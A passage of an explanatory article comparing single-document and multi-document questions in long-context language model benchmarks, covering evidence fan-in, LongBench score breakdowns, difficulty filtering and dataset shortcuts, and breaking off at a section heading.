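# Single-document and multi-document questions as separate tests of long-context language models

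## What the two kinds of test ask of a model

Long-context benchmarks are standard sets of questions that measure how well a language model uses a long text. Many report one score for questions about a single document and another for questions that draw on several. The *context* is all the text a model receives with the question. Developers measure it in words or in *tokens*, the words and pieces of words into which software splits a model's input. Each model has a context window, the largest number of tokens it can handle at once, including its own output. According to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*, 200,000 tokens come to about 500 pages. Anthropic lists windows of one million tokens, or about 2,500 pages at the same rate, for its current models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5.

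A model receives multiple documents as one sequence, joined end to end, in which only titles, tags or separators show where one document stops and the next begins. *Constructing Datasets for Multi-hop Reading Comprehension Across Documents* (Welbl, Stenetorp and Riedel, 2017) puts separator tokens between documents and calls the result a "superdocument". *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) starts each passage with a number and a title. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends wrapping each document in tags along with the name of its source.

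### Two questions about the same reports

Suppose that the context holds the 2025 annual reports of three invented companies.

| Company | Revenue | Operating profit | Dealings with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder Foods | $420 million | $42 million | Paid $31 million to Cedar Freight, its main haulier |
| Birch Tools | $310 million | $40.3 million | None |
| Cedar Freight (year ends in June; figures in thousands) | $655,000 | $58,950 | Received $29,000 from Alder Foods |

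A *single-document question* can be answered from one document. For example, the answer to "What was Birch Tools' operating profit?" is $40.3 million, which is in Birch's report. That report is the *evidence document*, and the other two are *distractors*, documents in the context that aren't needed to answer the question. A *multi-document question* requires evidence from at least two documents. Answering "Which of the three companies had the highest operating margin?" requires dividing profit by revenue for each company. The margins are 10% for Alder, 13% for Birch and 9% for Cedar, so the answer is Birch.

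Between them, questions of these two types can call for six operations:

- Locate the evidence. The Birch question needs one line of one report; the margin question needs six figures from three reports.
- Read it correctly, for instance by taking operating profit and not net profit.
- Keep track of its source. Every report has a line for operating profit, and Alder's figure would make a plausible wrong answer about Birch.
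- Align comparable items. Cedar's revenue looks a thousand times too large or too small until the reader notices the unit, and its year covers different months.
- Combine the results, here with three divisions and a ranking.
- Handle overlap or conflict. Asked how much Alder paid Cedar, a model finds $31 million in one report and $29 million in the other. These are two records of the same dealings over different twelve-month periods, so adding them to get $60 million would be a mistake.

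Single-document questions can also require source tracking and combining. Source tracking is needed whenever the context contains a similar distractor. Calculating Birch's margin requires combining within one document, because the model must divide one figure in Birch's report by another. *LongBench v2* (Bai, Tu and colleagues, 2024) classes putting the minor events of a novel in order as a single-document task, though this can require more combining than comparing two short news items. A properly designed multi-document question is only guaranteed to need more than one document.

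### From one passage to several documents

Research on machine question answering began to use large collections of questions about short passages in the mid-2010s. For *SQuAD*, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) collected 107,785 question-answer pairs on paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles, with each answer a stretch of text from the paragraph. Of the 192 questions they labelled by hand, only 13.6% required combining several sentences.

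Welbl and colleagues argued that the field had to move beyond facts stated in one document, and they built a dataset called WikiHop to help it do so. In their main example, the question is which country the Hanging Gardens of Mumbai are in. The article on the gardens mentions Mumbai but not India, and the article on Mumbai gives the country. To produce many such questions, they started from known facts, dropped any whose answer already appeared in the article on its subject, and followed links through at most three articles until they reached the answer. They also kept articles leading to wrong answers of the right type, such as Pakistan and Somalia. The average context had about 14 documents, each only the opening paragraph of an article. Following links makes a question likely to need several documents but doesn't guarantee it, because one paragraph may give away the answer.

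*HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) instead had crowd workers read two Wikipedia paragraphs and write a question that required both. Most of the 113,000 questions are "bridge" questions. For example, to say when the singer of Radiohead was born, a reader first has to find out that he is Thom Yorke and then look up Yorke's birthday. The rest are comparisons, such as whether Michael Jordan or Kobe Bryant played for more basketball teams. In the standard setting, *HotpotQA* shuffles the two evidence paragraphs with eight distractor paragraphs chosen for their similarity to the question.

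These contexts were short. Later designers lengthened them, sometimes by reusing the same questions with fuller Wikipedia text, as LongBench did in 2023. *CorpusQA* (2026) uses hundreds of documents and millions of tokens, whereas earlier multi-document tests typically had fewer than a dozen documents.

### Length, document count, fan-in and hops

Four quantities describe what a model must handle in such a test. *Total length*, *L*, is the number of tokens or words in the context. *Document count*, *N*, is the number of documents in the context, including any that the question doesn't require. *Fan-in*, *k*, is the number of distinct evidence documents needed to answer the question. The fourth is the number of *hops*, where a hop is one step of a chain in which the reader needs a fact from one place to find or use the next fact.

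Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AuthTrace*, give fan-in a formal definition. If *E\** is the set of quotations that support the answer, each quotation *e* paired with its document *d*, then

k = |{d : (d, e) ∈ E\*}|.

A question's fan-in, k, is the number of essays its quotations come from. Five quotations from one essay give k = 1, and two quotations from two essays give k = 2. The paper groups its questions into k = 1, k = 2 and k ≥ 3, and notes that fan-in does not capture everything that makes a question hard.

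In the company reports, each quantity can change without the others. Adding forty reports raises N from 3 to 43 and increases L, but the question about Birch's profit still has k = 1. Cutting every report to two pages lowers L but doesn't change N or k, provided the needed lines remain. The margin question has k = 3 and no chain, since a reader can look up the companies in any order. "What revenue did Alder's main haulier report?" has a smaller fan-in, k = 2, but takes two hops, because a reader can't choose the second report before reading the first. A chain can also occur within one document, for example when page 3 of a report names the largest factory and page 90 gives that factory's workforce.

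HotpotQA's two question types differ in the same way. Both have N = 10 and k = 2, and Yang and colleagues call both multi-hop, but only bridge questions contain a chain. An October 2026 study, *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, is designed to separate these quantities. Its experiments hide short pieces of evidence in long, unrelated text. Some questions need one or two hops with a single piece of evidence, others need two hops with both pieces written out, and a separate condition uses pairs of contradictory pieces.

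Benchmarks use the word "multi-document" for different combinations of these values. Liu and colleagues gave models 10, 20 or 30 passages from Wikipedia, exactly one of which contained the answer. They called this multi-document question answering, but N is high and k = 1, so under the definitions above every question is a single-document question among distractors. Each passage had at most 100 tokens, so ten passages made a context of about a thousand tokens, and L rose with N.

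*Leave No Document Behind* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces Loong, a benchmark built from financial reports, legal cases and academic papers. Each test has about 11 documents, and the average length is above 100,000 tokens. Loong therefore has nearly the same number of documents (N) as the ten-passage contexts of Liu and colleagues, but roughly a hundred times the length (L). Three of its four task types require evidence from many documents (a high k): the model must compare values across documents, sort documents into groups, or follow a chain through them. The fourth type, "spotlight locating", makes up 250 of the 1,600 tests and places the evidence in just one document among others from the same field. It is an exception to the paper's description of every document in a test as relevant to the answer. Loong's overall score therefore combines tests where k = 1 with tests where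 k can approach N.

Papers can disagree even about how to classify a whole benchmark. Bai, Tu and colleagues put 125 LongBench v2 questions in a multi-document category and require their answers to draw on several of the documents provided. *CorpusQA*, however, places the benchmark among tests of recall and reasoning within "a single, concatenated text". Both descriptions are partly right, because the model receives every context as one sequence. Determining what a score measures therefore requires checking what evidence each question needs.

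### Why designers report two scores

Part of the reason is that people use models for both jobs. A lawyer may want to know what one contract provides on termination, while an analyst, in an example from Wang and colleagues, wants to follow a company through several years of reports. Success at the lawyer's task is weak evidence of success at the analyst's. Summarization contests separated one source from several in the early 2000s, and the division remains in question answering. The model report *Unified Audio Intelligence Without Regressing on Text Intelligence* (July 2026) lists single-document and multi-document questions as separate categories. *PolicyLong* (2026) describes some LongBench v2 categories as tests of document-level understanding and others as tests of combining evidence from different sources.

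Designers also expect different failures. On a single-document question, a model can miss the passage or misread it. On a multi-document question, it can also find only some of the evidence, credit a figure to the wrong company, or combine correct figures wrongly. The risk of finding only some of the evidence grows with the number of documents needed. If a model finds each evidence document independently with probability 0.95, it finds all k of them with probability 0.95^k, which is 95% for k = 1, 77% for k = 5 and 57% for k = 11. In practice the finds are hardly independent, so these figures illustrate the tendency but can't be used to predict how a particular model will do.

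*Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* (2026) uses SQuAD to test the extraction of evidence from one small region and HotpotQA to test integration across documents. It chooses these datasets because it expects integration to be more sensitive to irrelevant text. This expectation is plausible, but confirming it would require a test that holds other differences between the datasets constant.

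Averaging the two scores can hide these differences. A model that scores 80% on single-document questions and 40% on multi-document ones has the same mean as a model that scores 60% on both, although a user with a stack of reports should prefer the second. *LongBench* (Bai, Lv and colleagues, 2023) advises against one overall average for a related reason, which is that the tasks that separate models most sharply would dominate the ranking. Its argument covers six categories, including summarization and code, and its main concern is artificial retrieval and counting tasks. The argument justifies reporting categories separately, but it does not establish that single-document and multi-document questions measure different abilities.

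### Scoring measures and baselines

Many of the older datasets use *F1*, a score for word overlap. Let precision, P, be the share of words in the model's answer that also occur in the reference answer, and recall, R, the share of words in the reference that occur in the model's answer. Then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Rajpurkar and colleagues ignored punctuation and articles, took the best match where a question had several reference answers, and averaged over all questions. In one of their examples, human readers disagreed between "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough". If the longer phrase is the reference, the shorter one has P = 1, R = 0.5 and F1 = 0.67, but it scores zero under *exact match*, which gives credit only for identical answers. F1 can also give wrong answers too much credit, as when "42 million dollars" scores the same 0.67 against a reference of "40.3 million dollars".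 Bai, Lv and colleagues point out that it may underrate models that tend to write long answers.

*Accuracy* is the share of questions answered correctly, but the criteria for a correct answer vary between benchmarks. Liu and colleagues accepted any output that contained a reference answer. Bai, Tu and colleagues considered F1 unreliable and wrote four-option multiple-choice questions, on which random guessing yields 25%. In tests on Loong, *Realize What Matters* (2026) has another language model grade each answer and counts only answers with perfect grades as correct. Subtracting an F1 score for one category from an accuracy for another therefore gives a number with no clear meaning. Even when two scores use the same measure, the difference between them should be labelled as absolute or relative, because a fall from 80% to 60% is a drop of 20 percentage points but a relative drop of 25%.

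Two further conditions help to explain a score. In the *no-context baseline*, the model sees only the question, so its score reflects memory and guessing. In the *evidence-only condition*, it also sees the evidence, but no distractors. Liu and colleagues ran both, calling them "closed-book" and "oracle". OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 56.1% of their questions correctly without documents and 88.3% with only the passage containing the answer, a difference of about 32 points. When that passage was in the middle of 20 or 30, accuracy could fall below 56.1%, which is worse than with no documents at all. The baseline matters just as much for newer models when the single-document and multi-document questions come from different sources. If one set uses Wikipedia and the other uses recent company filings, memory will probably raise the Wikipedia score more.

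The evidence-only condition helps to separate failures to find evidence from failures to use it. On HotpotQA, the 2018 system that Yang and colleagues tested rose from an F1 of 58.3 with eight distractors to 63.6 with the two evidence paragraphs alone, so most of its shortfall came from reading and combining the evidence. The gain was larger on a version of WikiHop that replaced the candidate answers with placeholders. There, the better of the two neural models that Welbl and colleagues tested went from 54.5% to 81.2% accuracy when it saw only the documents leading to the answer. But removing the distractors also removed most of the plausible wrong answers, so part of the 27-point gain came from easier guessing.

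## Scores on general long-context benchmarks

General long-context benchmarks test question answering alongside other tasks, such as summarization and code completion, and report a separate score for each category. Three of the most detailed share the LongBench name but divide their questions by different criteria, so a five-point drop on one isn't equivalent to a five-point drop on another.

### LongBench and its Chinese datasets

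The original LongBench of 2023 contains eight question-answering datasets. Bai, Lv and colleagues labelled four of them single-document and four multi-document. Each group has three English datasets and one Chinese dataset.

In the single-document group, NarrativeQA has questions about long stories, and Qasper has questions about research papers on language processing. The team created the other two datasets, MultiFieldQA in English and in Chinese, from legal documents, government reports, encyclopedias and academic papers. Three PhD students wrote the questions and answers, and the team kept the position of the evidence fairly random. Each context is one document, with no distractor documents.

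The English multi-document datasets, HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue, all come from Wikipedia. 2WikiMultihopQA's questions come from templates and take up to five hops, while MuSiQue joins simple questions into chains of up to four hops. The original datasets supply two to four evidence paragraphs per question and some distracting ones. To lengthen the contexts, the team used the full Wikipedia text around these paragraphs. They put in the evidence texts, added distractors until the context reached a maximum length, and shuffled the texts, so the number of documents depends on the length of the articles. For DuReader, the Chinese dataset, they fixed the number at 20 by adding arbitrarily chosen documents to the related ones.

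GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k, the strongest of the eight models in the 2023 tests, scored 45.1 on single-document questions and 36.2 on multi-document questions. That is a drop of 8.9 points, or 20% in relative terms. Each figure is the plain average of four dataset scores, and the two Chinese scores are far apart, at 61.2 for MultiFieldQA and 28.7 for DuReader. With the English datasets alone, the averages are

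- single-document: (23.6 + 43.3 + 52.3) / 3 = 39.7
- multi-document: (51.6 + 37.7 + 26.9) / 3 = 38.7

and the drop is 1.0 point. The Chinese pair accounts for the other 7.9 points. MultiFieldQA raises the single-document average by 5.4, and DuReader lowers the multi-document average by 2.5.

Part of the 32.5-point difference between the Chinese scores comes from the use of different measures. LongBench scores MultiFieldQA by F1 but DuReader by Rouge-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that an answer and its reference share in the same order. DuReader's questions come from a search engine and a question-and-answer site, where a good answer may be several sentences long and can take many forms. A correct answer loses credit if its wording differs from the reference. Nobody can tell from these scores how much of the difference comes from the measure and how much from the questions,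 the sources or the number of documents.

The same recalculation gives different results for other models. In this table, a negative drop means that the multi-document score was higher.

| Model | Single, all | Multi, all | Drop | Single, English | Multi, English | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k | 45.1 | 36.2 | 8.9 | 39.7 | 38.7 | 1.0 |
| Llama2-7B-chat-4k | 21.7 | 18.2 | 3.5 | 24.9 | 22.5 | 2.4 |
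| LongChat-v1.5-7B-32k | 28.8 | 20.3 | 8.5 | 28.7 | 20.6 | 8.1 |
| XGen-7B-8k | 22.1 | 18.0 | 4.1 | 24.6 | 20.4 | 4.2 |
| InternLM-7B-8k | 21.4 | 17.9 | 3.5 | 17.4 | 20.2 | −2.8 |
| ChatGLM2-6B | 25.6 | 16.2 | 9.4 | 23.1 | 16.2 | 6.9 |
| ChatGLM2-6B-32k | 37.6 | 34.7 | 2.9 | 32.9 | 33.7 | −0.7 |
| Vicuna-v1.5-7B-16k | 31.8 | 18.8 | 13.0 | 28.0 | 18.6 | 9.4 |

On the English datasets, LongChat and Vicuna still score 8 to 9 points lower on multi-document questions than on single-document ones, while two models score slightly higher. The 32k version of ChatGLM2 is the same model as the original with further training on longer text. That training raised its single-document average in English by about 10 points and doubled its multi-document average, which eliminated the gap between them. LongChat also has a longer window but still does worse on multi-document questions, so a longer window alone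 doesn't have this effect.

Memory also partly explains why GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k scored nearly the same on single-document and multi-document questions. With no context, the model averaged 25.2 on the English multi-document datasets and 10.9 on the single-document ones, probably because its training data included Wikipedia. Supplying the documents added 28.8 points on single-document questions but only 13.5 on multi-document ones. Bai and colleagues propose this kind of gain as a measure of how well a model uses its context. The measure is rough because a model gets no credit for finding an answer that it could also have recalled. In the most extreme case, Llama2-7B-chat-4k scored 9.8 on MuSiQue without the articles and 9.4 with them. Its context window was too small for most of the text, and the testers cut the middle out of any input that didn't fit.

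Shortening the context can reverse which type of question gets the higher average score. In another experiment, the model saw only the seven 200-word chunks that a search tool ranked most similar to the question. GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k then averaged 37.6 on English single-document questions and 40.6 on English multi-document ones. Within the multi-document group, its scores rose on 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue but fell on HotpotQA, so shortening the context didn't have a consistent effect.

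Researchers still use these categories. *Global Importance Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (2026), a paper on reducing the memory models need for long inputs, uses only LongBench's English tasks. The single-document and multi-document question categories then have three datasets each, all scored by F1. This avoids the problem with the Chinese pair, but the two categories still differ in their sources.

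### How LongBench v2 selects its questions

For LongBench v2, Bai, Tu and colleagues recruited 97 people who had degrees from top universities or were studying for them. These annotators uploaded documents they had read or used themselves, totaling at least 8,192 words, and wrote a four-option question with its answer and supporting evidence. Their guidelines were to avoid simple lookups and questions that required counting more than about ten things.

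The annotation rules prohibited irrelevant documents in multi-document questions and required legal, financial and government questions to use information from every document. If annotators followed these rules, the number of documents needed to answer a question is close to the number provided, whereas most documents in LongBench are distractors. The rules alone don't establish whether the finished questions need several documents.

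Each question then went through two difficulty checks. First, three language models, GPT-4o-mini, GLM-4-Air and GLM-4-Flash, tried to answer it, and the annotator had to revise it if all three succeeded. Then a human expert tried, using a search function. If the expert answered correctly within three minutes, the question also went back for revision. After 15 minutes, experts could answer "I don't know". Annotators earned 100 yuan for an accepted question and 50 more if it was hard, meaning that at least two of the models failed and the expert couldn't solve it within ten minutes.

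The benchmark has 175 single-document and 125 multi-document questions. The multi-document contexts are shorter, with a median of 34,000 words compared with 51,000 for the single-document contexts. One reason is that 72 of the single-document questions are about novels, which have no counterpart in the multi-document category.

The experts who checked the questions also provided the human scores, which were 55% on single-document questions and 36% on multi-document ones. A similar drop appears in the combined results for academic, legal, financial and government documents, the four fields found in both categories, so the novels don't explain it. Based on the published percentages, experts correctly answered 54 of 103 single-document questions (52%) and 31 of 102 multi-document questions (30%) in those fields. Their scores fell from 50% to 22% on both academic and government documents but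 rose from 53% to 64% on legal ones, where the samples are only 19 and 14 questions.

Several features of the procedure make the human figures hard to interpret. The 22% on multi-document academic questions is below the 25% expected from random guessing. Experts also spent less time on multi-document questions, with a median of 6.1 minutes against 8.9 for single-document questions. And the three-minute rule lowered the human score by removing quick correct answers but keeping quick wrong ones. This effect was probably modest overall, since the experts rejected only 7% of submissions as too easy, but it would matter more if those rejections fell mainly in one category.

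### Model scores on LongBench v2

GPT-4o scored 48.6% on single-document questions and 44.0% on multi-document questions. GLM-4-Plus scored slightly higher on multi-document questions, with 42.4% compared to 41.7% on single-document ones. Both models answered without writing out their reasoning first.

Category scores for newer models are scarce. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) audits the documents that developers published with four flagship long-context models. It lists only one LongBench v2 score, an overall 51.5 for the base version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Bai and colleagues' official leaderboard splits scores by difficulty and length but not by category, and its newest entries are from July 2025. *LongHarness Bench* (2026) reports 62% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, but on a mixed set of only 50 LongBench v2 questions.

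SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) gives separate scores for single-document and multi-document questions. The South Korean company compared its A.X K2 with three other models, all with reasoning switched on. In the table, the report's results for the full set of questions appear below those of five models from 2024.

| Model | Tested | Single-document | Multi-document | Drop (points) | 95% interval for the drop |
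|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B-Chat | 2024 | 30.9% | 27.2% | 3.7 | −7 to +14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2024 | 34.9% | 30.4% | 4.5 | −6 to +15 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 2024 | 40.6% | 35.2% | 5.4 | −6 to +16 |
| GLM-4-Plus | 2024 | 41.7% | 42.4% | −0.7 | −12 to +11 |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 48.6% | 44.0% | 4.6 | −7 to +16 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 2026 | 62.3% | 58.4% | 3.9 | −7 to +15 |
| GLM-5.1 | 2026 | 63.4% | 57.6% | 5.8 | −5 to +17 |
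| A.X K2 | 2026 | 62.3% | 60.8% | 1.5 | −10 to +13 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 2026 | 60.6% | 53.6% | 7.0 | −4 to +18 |

The last column shows how much of each drop could be due to the particular questions in the benchmark. If a model answers a share p₁ of n₁ single-document questions correctly and a share p₂ of n₂ multi-document questions, the standard error of the difference is

SE = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ).

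For GPT-4o, the standard error is √(0.486 × 0.514/175 + 0.440 × 0.560/125) = 0.058, or 5.8 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so the drop is 4.6 ± 11.4 points, or roughly −7 to +16. The data are consistent with a large drop, no drop or a moderate advantage for multi-document questions. Every model's interval includes zero, but the interval for the human experts, calculated the same way, is about 8 to 30 points.

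Eight of the nine models did worse on multi-document questions, but all nine answered the same 300 questions. Their agreement suggests that these 125 multi-document questions are slightly harder for language models than these 175 single-document ones. It is much weaker evidence about how models would do on a new set of questions, and testing more models would not make up for having too few questions.

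SK Telecom's report illustrates this fragility. LongBench v2 is supposed to be entirely in English, but the company found Chinese characters in 87 of the 503 questions or their contexts, some of them in Japanese passages. When it removed those items and rescored the models, Nemotron 3 Ultra's drop from single-document to multi-document questions shrank from 7.0 points to 3.9, while GLM-5.1's grew from 5.8 to 6.5. Nemotron's change came mostly from the removal of 17 multi-document questions, of which it had answered only six correctly. SK Telecom advises treating the category results as broad indicators.

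Scores have risen a great deal since 2024, but the average drop from single-document to multi-document questions hasn't clearly changed. It was 3.5 points for the five older models and 4.6 for the four newer ones, a difference far too small to interpret. The newer models beat the human experts by 6 to 8 points on single-document questions and by 18 to 25 on multi-document ones, so the large drop in human scores is of little use for predicting how models will do.

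Guessing also makes the drops look smaller. If a model knows the answers to a share q of the questions and guesses among the four options on the rest, its expected score is q + 0.25(1 − q). GPT-4o's two scores then imply q = 31.5% and q = 25.3%, which are 6.1 points apart instead of 4.6. Prior knowledge could make the drops look larger, because models tend to do better on the single-document questions even without the documents.

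### How a difficulty filter changes the gap

LongBench v2 filters out easy questions to keep the benchmark challenging, but this also affects the comparison between single-document and multi-document questions. If single-document questions are easier to begin with, the filter will reject more of them, and annotators will replace them with harder ones. The final questions in the two categories will then be closer in difficulty than the ones people would naturally ask.

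A simple calculation shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that each of the three screening models answers a draft question correctly with probability p, independently of the others. All three succeed with probability p³, and the filter removes those questions. Among the questions that remain, each screening model's expected accuracy is

(p − p³) / (1 − p³).

With p = 0.8 for single-document drafts and p = 0.5 for multi-document drafts, accuracy after filtering is 59% and 43%, respectively. Filtering narrows the gap from 30 points to 16, although the models have not changed. The exact numbers would differ in practice because the screening models' errors overlap and annotators revise questions rather than just deleting them.

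This calculation applies only to the screening models. The effect on another model depends on how easy the same questions are for it. GPT-4o has the same developer as GPT-4o-mini, and GLM-4-Plus has the same developer as the two GLM screening models, so the filter may have made the benchmark harder for GPT-4o and GLM-4-Plus than for unrelated models. The payment for hard questions adds to the filter's effect, because annotators in both categories were working toward the same standard of difficulty.

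Filtering can also let easy questions through. The screening models could read at most 128,000 tokens, and the platform cut the middle out of anything longer. If this removed the evidence, the models could fail a simple question and the filter would keep it. This is most likely for multi-document financial questions, whose median context is 129,000 words. A newer model with a larger window might find such questions easy, so its score would drop less from single-document to multi-document questions even if it were no better at combining documents.

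The drop on LongBench v2 is therefore an estimate for questions that passed this filter. Readers can't use it to predict the drop on ordinary requests, because many single-document questions there are the simple lookups that the guidelines excluded.

### Full and partial context in LongBench Pro

*LongBench Pro* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) divides questions by how much of the context they need. A "full" task requires evidence from several distant parts of the context, and a "partial" task relies mainly on one local part. The benchmark has 1,500 samples in English and Chinese, with contexts from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. The samples cover 25 tasks, 14 full and 11 partial, with 60 samples per task.

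Five language models drafted the questions, and human annotators checked them. The annotators generally discarded questions that all five models answered correctly, so these questions were also filtered for difficulty.

The models that Chen and colleagues compared scored between 7.32 and 10.84 points lower on full tasks than on partial ones. By contrast, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model tested, lost only 2.7 points when the context grew from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. The comparison of full and partial tasks uses 840 full-task samples and 660 partial-task samples, far more than LongBench v2 has.

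But the full/partial label is independent of the number of documents, so this is not a comparison of one document with several. The developers collected both single-document and multi-document contexts. Putting the shuffled parts of a story back in order and finding every spelling mistake in a text are both full tasks, and both can involve a single document (k = 1). A partial task can ask about one document among many (high N).

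Three of the full tasks also have no partial counterpart, including the search for spelling mistakes and a task that ranks words by frequency. Some matched tasks use different measures. For sorting documents into groups, the full version gives credit when the output contains the reference answer, while the partial version uses F1. Some of the 7-to-11-point gap may come from these differences rather than from how widely the evidence is spread.

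Two pairs of tasks in the benchmark's appendix come closer to contrasting single-document and multi-document questions, and each pair uses the same measure for both tasks. The first pair is "Multi-Doc Integration QA" (T3.1) and "Single-Hop Fact QA" (T3.2), both multiple-choice. The T3.2 example asks for the topic categories listed for a research paper. The T3.1 example asks which description does not fit a character, based on a conversation among passengers on a coach. This appears to concern a single story, despite the task's name. Chen and colleagues checked the labels of 300 samples and found 99.3% correct, but their definition of T3.1 requires only "multi-hop information" and doesn't mention documents. The two tasks also differ in the number of reasoning steps as well as in how widely the evidence is spread.

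The other pair involves calculation. In the example for "Structured Multi-Source Consistency Verification" (T8.1), a model receives two tables. It must compute each sales amount in the first from the unit price, quantity and tax, compare it with the amount in the second, and list the invoices that don't match. In the example for "Single-Source Targeted Aggregation" (T8.2), the model receives one table of share repurchases and must calculate the percentage change from each of two months to a third. Because T8.1 requires two sources, this pair is the closest match to the distinction between multi-document and single-document questions. But T8.1 also requires a calculation for every invoice, while T8.2 requires only two, so a model could do worse on T8.1 just because it has more chances to make an arithmetic mistake.

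Chen and colleagues report results for the eleven broader task groups, which combine the two tasks in each pair. Separate scores would help, but with 60 samples per task and accuracy near 50%, the 95% interval for the difference between T8.1 and T8.2 would still be about ±18 points.

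## Whether the questions need several documents

A question is usually called "multi-document" because its designers wrote it to require several documents. A model may still answer it without combining documents. It can recall the answer from its training data, or it can narrow down the possible answers from the form of the question and guess, since "in what city" limits the answer to cities and a list of options limits it further. It can also find a single passage that reveals the answer.

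*From Crawled to Published* (2025) examines 34 multi-hop questions that a search-based system answered correctly without retrieving all the annotated evidence. In 26 cases, one retrieved passage was enough. For example, when asked which film stars Rose McGowan and features the daughter of the character Earl McGraw, the system found one of three annotated pieces of evidence and correctly named *Planet Terror*. In the other eight cases, the retrieved text didn't contain the answer, and the paper attributes the system's success to memory.

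### One paragraph instead of two

Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, give an example from HotpotQA. The question asks for the former name of the animal whose habitat a Congolese nature reserve protects. The intended route has two hops:

1. The paragraph on the reserve names the animal, the bonobo.
2. The paragraph on the bonobo gives its former name, the pygmy chimpanzee.

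The eight distractors describe other reserves, parks, islands and a French commune. Only one of the ten paragraphs is about an animal, so a reader can copy the former name from it without learning which animal the reserve protects. One document is therefore enough, although the annotation implies k = 2. Adding a paragraph about another animal with a former name would block this shortcut, so whether a question needs several documents depends partly on its distractors.

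To find out how common such questions are, Min and colleagues trained BERT, a language model from 2018, to read each paragraph separately. For every paragraph, the model produced an answer and a score for how likely the paragraph was to contain no answer. The final answer came from the paragraph with the lowest score. This system could not connect two paragraphs, but it reached an F1 of 67.1, compared with 69.8 for the best system on the public leaderboard. It still scored 52.1 when the researchers cut each question to five words, starting from the question word, which reduces the bonobo question to "What is the former name".

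People could also answer many bridge questions without all the evidence. Graduate students scored 87.4 F1 on 200 of these questions with all ten paragraphs, and a second group scored 82.1 without the evidence paragraph that leads to the answer. The researchers sorted another 100 bridge questions by hand and found that only 27 needed both hops. Of the rest, 35 had distractors too weak to rule out a one-paragraph answer, 26 contained conditions that a reader could ignore, 8 asked for a single fact, and 4 had faulty answers. The single-paragraph system was less successful on comparison questions that require both sides of the comparison. It scored 54.5 on these, close to chance for questions that mostly offer two possible answers.

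Harder distractors did less to make the questions require several documents than a first test suggested. Min and colleagues chose new distractors that the single-paragraph system misidentified as evidence, and its F1 fell to 46.8. After training on similar distractors, its F1 recovered to 60.1.

In *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, Chen and Durrett (2019) tested a model that scored each sentence without seeing the others. It picked a sentence containing the answer for 57.2% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 5.4% for a random choice. Picking the sentence is easier than giving the answer, because one sentence may contain several candidates. They also turned HotpotQA into a ten-option multiple-choice test. A model that saw only the question and the options scored 68.0%, and a stronger model that also had the passages scored 70.0%. The nine wrong options were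 names drawn at random from the passages, so many were probably the wrong type of answer. Still, the result is a reason to be wary of any multiple-choice benchmark without a no-context baseline.

These experiments show that a restricted model can take shortcuts, but not how often an ordinary model does. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?*, estimated this by running a model twice on each question, each time without one of the two evidence paragraphs, and keeping the more confident answer. Neither run had both paragraphs, so a correct answer could not come from combining them. The language model XLNet had an F1 of 71.9 on HotpotQA and kept 54.4 of those points under this procedure. The other 17.5 points are possible evidence that it connected facts, but a much simpler system had a remainder of roughly the same size. The paper acknowledges that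 the estimate gives too little credit to a model that already knows one fact and correctly connects it to the other.

### How MuSiQue blocks shortcuts

The same team then tried to build a dataset without these weaknesses. *MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) starts from a probability argument. If a model answers each step correctly with probability p, independently of the others, it completes a k-step chain with probability p^k. If it can answer the last step alone with probability r, r stays the same as the chain grows. With p = 0.8 and four steps, the model completes the full chain 41% of the time, so a model with r = 0.6 does better by skipping the first three steps. The team aimed to make r smaller than p^k.

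They joined single-paragraph questions from five existing datasets. "Who was the first President of Namibia?" has the answer Sam Nujoma, and "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" has the answer Hifikepunye Pohamba. Together they make "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" Several safeguards followed:

- The team deleted the linking name from the second question and gave a trained model the evidence paragraph with nine distractors. If the model could still answer "Who succeeded ...?", they dropped the pair. Only 26.5% of second questions passed.
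- They also dropped pairs whose first question a model could answer without its paragraph.
- Training questions shared no component question, component answer or evidence paragraph with test questions, which limited memorization.
- Each context had 20 paragraphs. The distractors came from the evidence for other questions in the pool, so they looked like evidence too.

Crowd workers wrote the final wording of about 25,000 questions, each with two to four hops. The table gives F1 scores for systems that can't connect the evidence or don't need to, with human scores for comparison. "Disconnected reasoning" is the two-run procedure from 2020, extended to longer chains and run with a model trained for the task.

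| Test | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| One paragraph only | 64.8 | 60.1 | 32.0 |
| Question only | 19.6 | 27.0 | 4.6 |
| Disconnected reasoning | 68.8 | 63.4 | 37.8 |
| Human readers | 84.5 | 83.2 | 78.0 |

Each safeguard lowered the one-paragraph score on MuSiQue. The score was 32.0 with all of them, 41.7 with distractors from the whole of Wikipedia, 59.2 without the filter for disconnected pairs, and 85.1 with an ordinary random split between training and test questions.

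But the one-paragraph score of 32.0 is still almost two-thirds of the best full system's 49.8. To reduce what a system could score from one paragraph, Trivedi and colleagues paired every question with an unanswerable version, which had the same wording but a context lacking the answer to one step. A system earned credit only if it recognized which of the two contexts was sufficient. The one-paragraph score then fell to 2.3, and the best system's fell to 34.8.

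The filters work only against the models the team used in 2021. A question those models couldn't answer without its paragraph may be easy for a newer model that knows much more, even without the paragraph.

### Removing one piece of evidence

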